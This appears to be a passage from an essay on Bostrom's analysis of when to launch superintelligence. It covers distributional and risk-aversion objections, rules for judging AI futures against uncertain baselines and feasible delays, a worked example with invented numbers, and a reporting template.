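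Averages also don't show who gains. Suppose a successful launch gives 1,400 years to the richest tenth of humanity and leaves everyone else with 40. The average is 176 years, so launching raises average life expectancy at any risk below 77%, even though it lowers life expectancy for nine people in ten at any risk above zero. Bostrom considers differences in age, health and wealth before the launch, but puts most questions about who shares in the benefits outside the paper's scope.

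Bostrom does consider differences in age, health and wealth. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off then shortens the best delay. The result reverses on the view that a life is complete at about 70 years, since the young would have a full life to lose and the old would not. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

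Risk aversion, at least in the form he uses, lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93% in the choice between launching and never launching. He bases this risk aversion on health-economics research, in which the value of a lifespan grows roughly as its length to the power 0.74. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between instant death and twice their remaining life, and would accept only if winning multiplied it by more than about 2.5. The research concerned ordinary medical choices, so applying it to a 1,400-year life is a bold extrapolation.

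The formula also gives the same result whether or not people die together. As Bostrom notes, x can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, so a 50% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of half the population. Yet if half the population died, the survivors could rebuild, which extinction would rule out. Most people would also call it monstrous to deliberately kill half of humanity to lengthen the lives of the rest. Bostrom has replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even when the numbers match. If so, we cannot decide whether to allow that progress from the numbers alone either.

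### Verdicts from uncertain baselines

A single number for the baseline hides most of these disagreements, so the first rule is to use a range. An AI future passes firmly if it scores at least as high as every plausible baseline, and fails firmly if it scores below all of them. If it meets some but not others, the verdict is "undetermined" and should be reported with the baseline at which the answer changes. "Passes if people would otherwise live less than 700 years" is more useful than a pass or a fail, because readers can compare it with their own expectations of medical progress.

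The range must include only baselines that somebody has a reason to believe. If it includes both a golden age and a nuclear winter, almost any verdict becomes undetermined, and a developer could avoid failing by adding a collapse. Evaluators can guard against this by choosing the baselines before they score the AI future and giving the evidence for each one.

Evaluators should also score both worlds under the same outside events. Suppose an AI future could be worth 30 to 70 and the baseline 20 to 60, and both low scores come from the same asteroid. The AI future is then 10 points better with or without the asteroid, so it clearly passes even though the ranges overlap.

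A second rule uses two tests and requires passing both. The first sets an absolute floor, for example a maximum probability that the future turns out badly, so that a bleak future can't pass just because the alternative was bleaker. The second requires that launching now be no worse than the best available delay, which rules out a pleasant future if delay would have led to a much better one.

"Available" means that somebody could carry out the delay. Bostrom describes three kinds:

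- A leading developer can use up its lead over its rivals. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but the present lead, whoever holds it, is only a few months.
- A government can impose a moratorium. It could last longer, but with more of the side effects that Bostrom lists for pauses in general.
- An international agreement can cover every country. It could prevent AI work from simply moving elsewhere, but only with tight global enforcement, which has dangers of its own.

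A ten-year delay that would be ideal in theory is a poor comparison if only a three-month delay is possible. But a laboratory that could delay for only three months on its own should not treat that as the limit if it could persuade its government to seek an agreement.

If no option passes both tests, people still have to choose. They should take the best one available and say that it falls short, instead of lowering the floor until something passes.

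### An example with three options

Suppose a group of governments can permit the launch of superintelligence now, agree to delay it for five years, or ban it permanently. The numbers in this example are invented. A successful launch leads to a future worth 90 and a failed one to a future worth 0. Launching now carries a 30% risk of failure. If the delay agreement holds, five years of safety work reduce that risk to 15%. If it breaks down, secret projects keep the risk at 30%, and there is also a 10% chance of a ruinous war before anyone launches. A permanent ban leads to a future worth 70 if it holds and 40 if it breaks down.

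| Option | Agreement holds | Agreement breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 63 | 63 |
| Wait five years | 76.5 | 56.7 |
| Permanent ban | 70 | 40 |

Waiting beats a permanent ban in both columns, so the governments can rule out the ban without agreeing on how likely cooperation is. Launching now beats waiting only if the agreement breaks down, so waiting is the better choice when the agreement has more than about a 32% chance of holding.

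Suppose advisers put that chance between 40% and 70%. The ban is then worth 52 to 61 on average, and waiting is worth 64.6 to 70.6. Launching now, at 63, therefore passes firmly against the no-AI baseline but fails firmly against the available delay. A developer who reported only the first comparison would be accurate but would omit the one that matters for the decision.

The governments also set a floor: the chance of a future worth less than 50 must not exceed 25%. Launching now fails because that chance is 30%. With a delay, the chance is 15% if the agreement holds and 37% if it breaks down. Waiting meets the floor only if the agreement is at least 55% likely to hold, and 55% lies inside the advisers' range. The verdict is that waiting is better than launching now but may still be too dangerous. The governments can work on better inspections, which could raise the agreement's chance of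 holding above 55%.

A different value function can reverse the choice. Suppose the governments count only the remaining years of people alive today, and value a success at 1,400 years. With a death rate of 2.5%, waiting is better only if the agreement has more than a 72% chance of holding, so launching now is better at every estimate in the advisers' range. With today's death rate of about 0.8%, the threshold falls to 43%, and waiting is better across nearly the whole range. People who disagree about the launch may therefore be disagreeing about whose lives count or how quickly people die, and further research into the AI system would not resolve either dispute.

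### A reporting template

A short report can set out each of these choices so that readers can replace the ones they reject.

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| What is under judgement | The decision to permit a launch now, by its effect on the whole future |
| Value function | Impersonal; 0 is a failed launch and 90 a successful one |
| Absolute floor | At most a 25% chance of a future worth less than 50 |
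| Comparison worlds | A five-year delay and a permanent ban, both by international agreement |
| Main uncertainty | A 40–70% chance that the agreement holds |
| Source of the estimates | Names of the advisers, their stake in the answer, and the date they fixed their method |
| Result against the floor | Fail: 30% |
| Result against the ban | Firm pass: 2 to 11 points better |
| Result against the delay | Firm fail: 1.6 to 7.6 points worse |
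| What would reverse the verdict | Less than a 32% chance that the agreement holds, or a value function that counts only people alive now |
| Who bears the cost of waiting | About 310 million people who would die during the five years at current rates, some of whom an early success might have saved |
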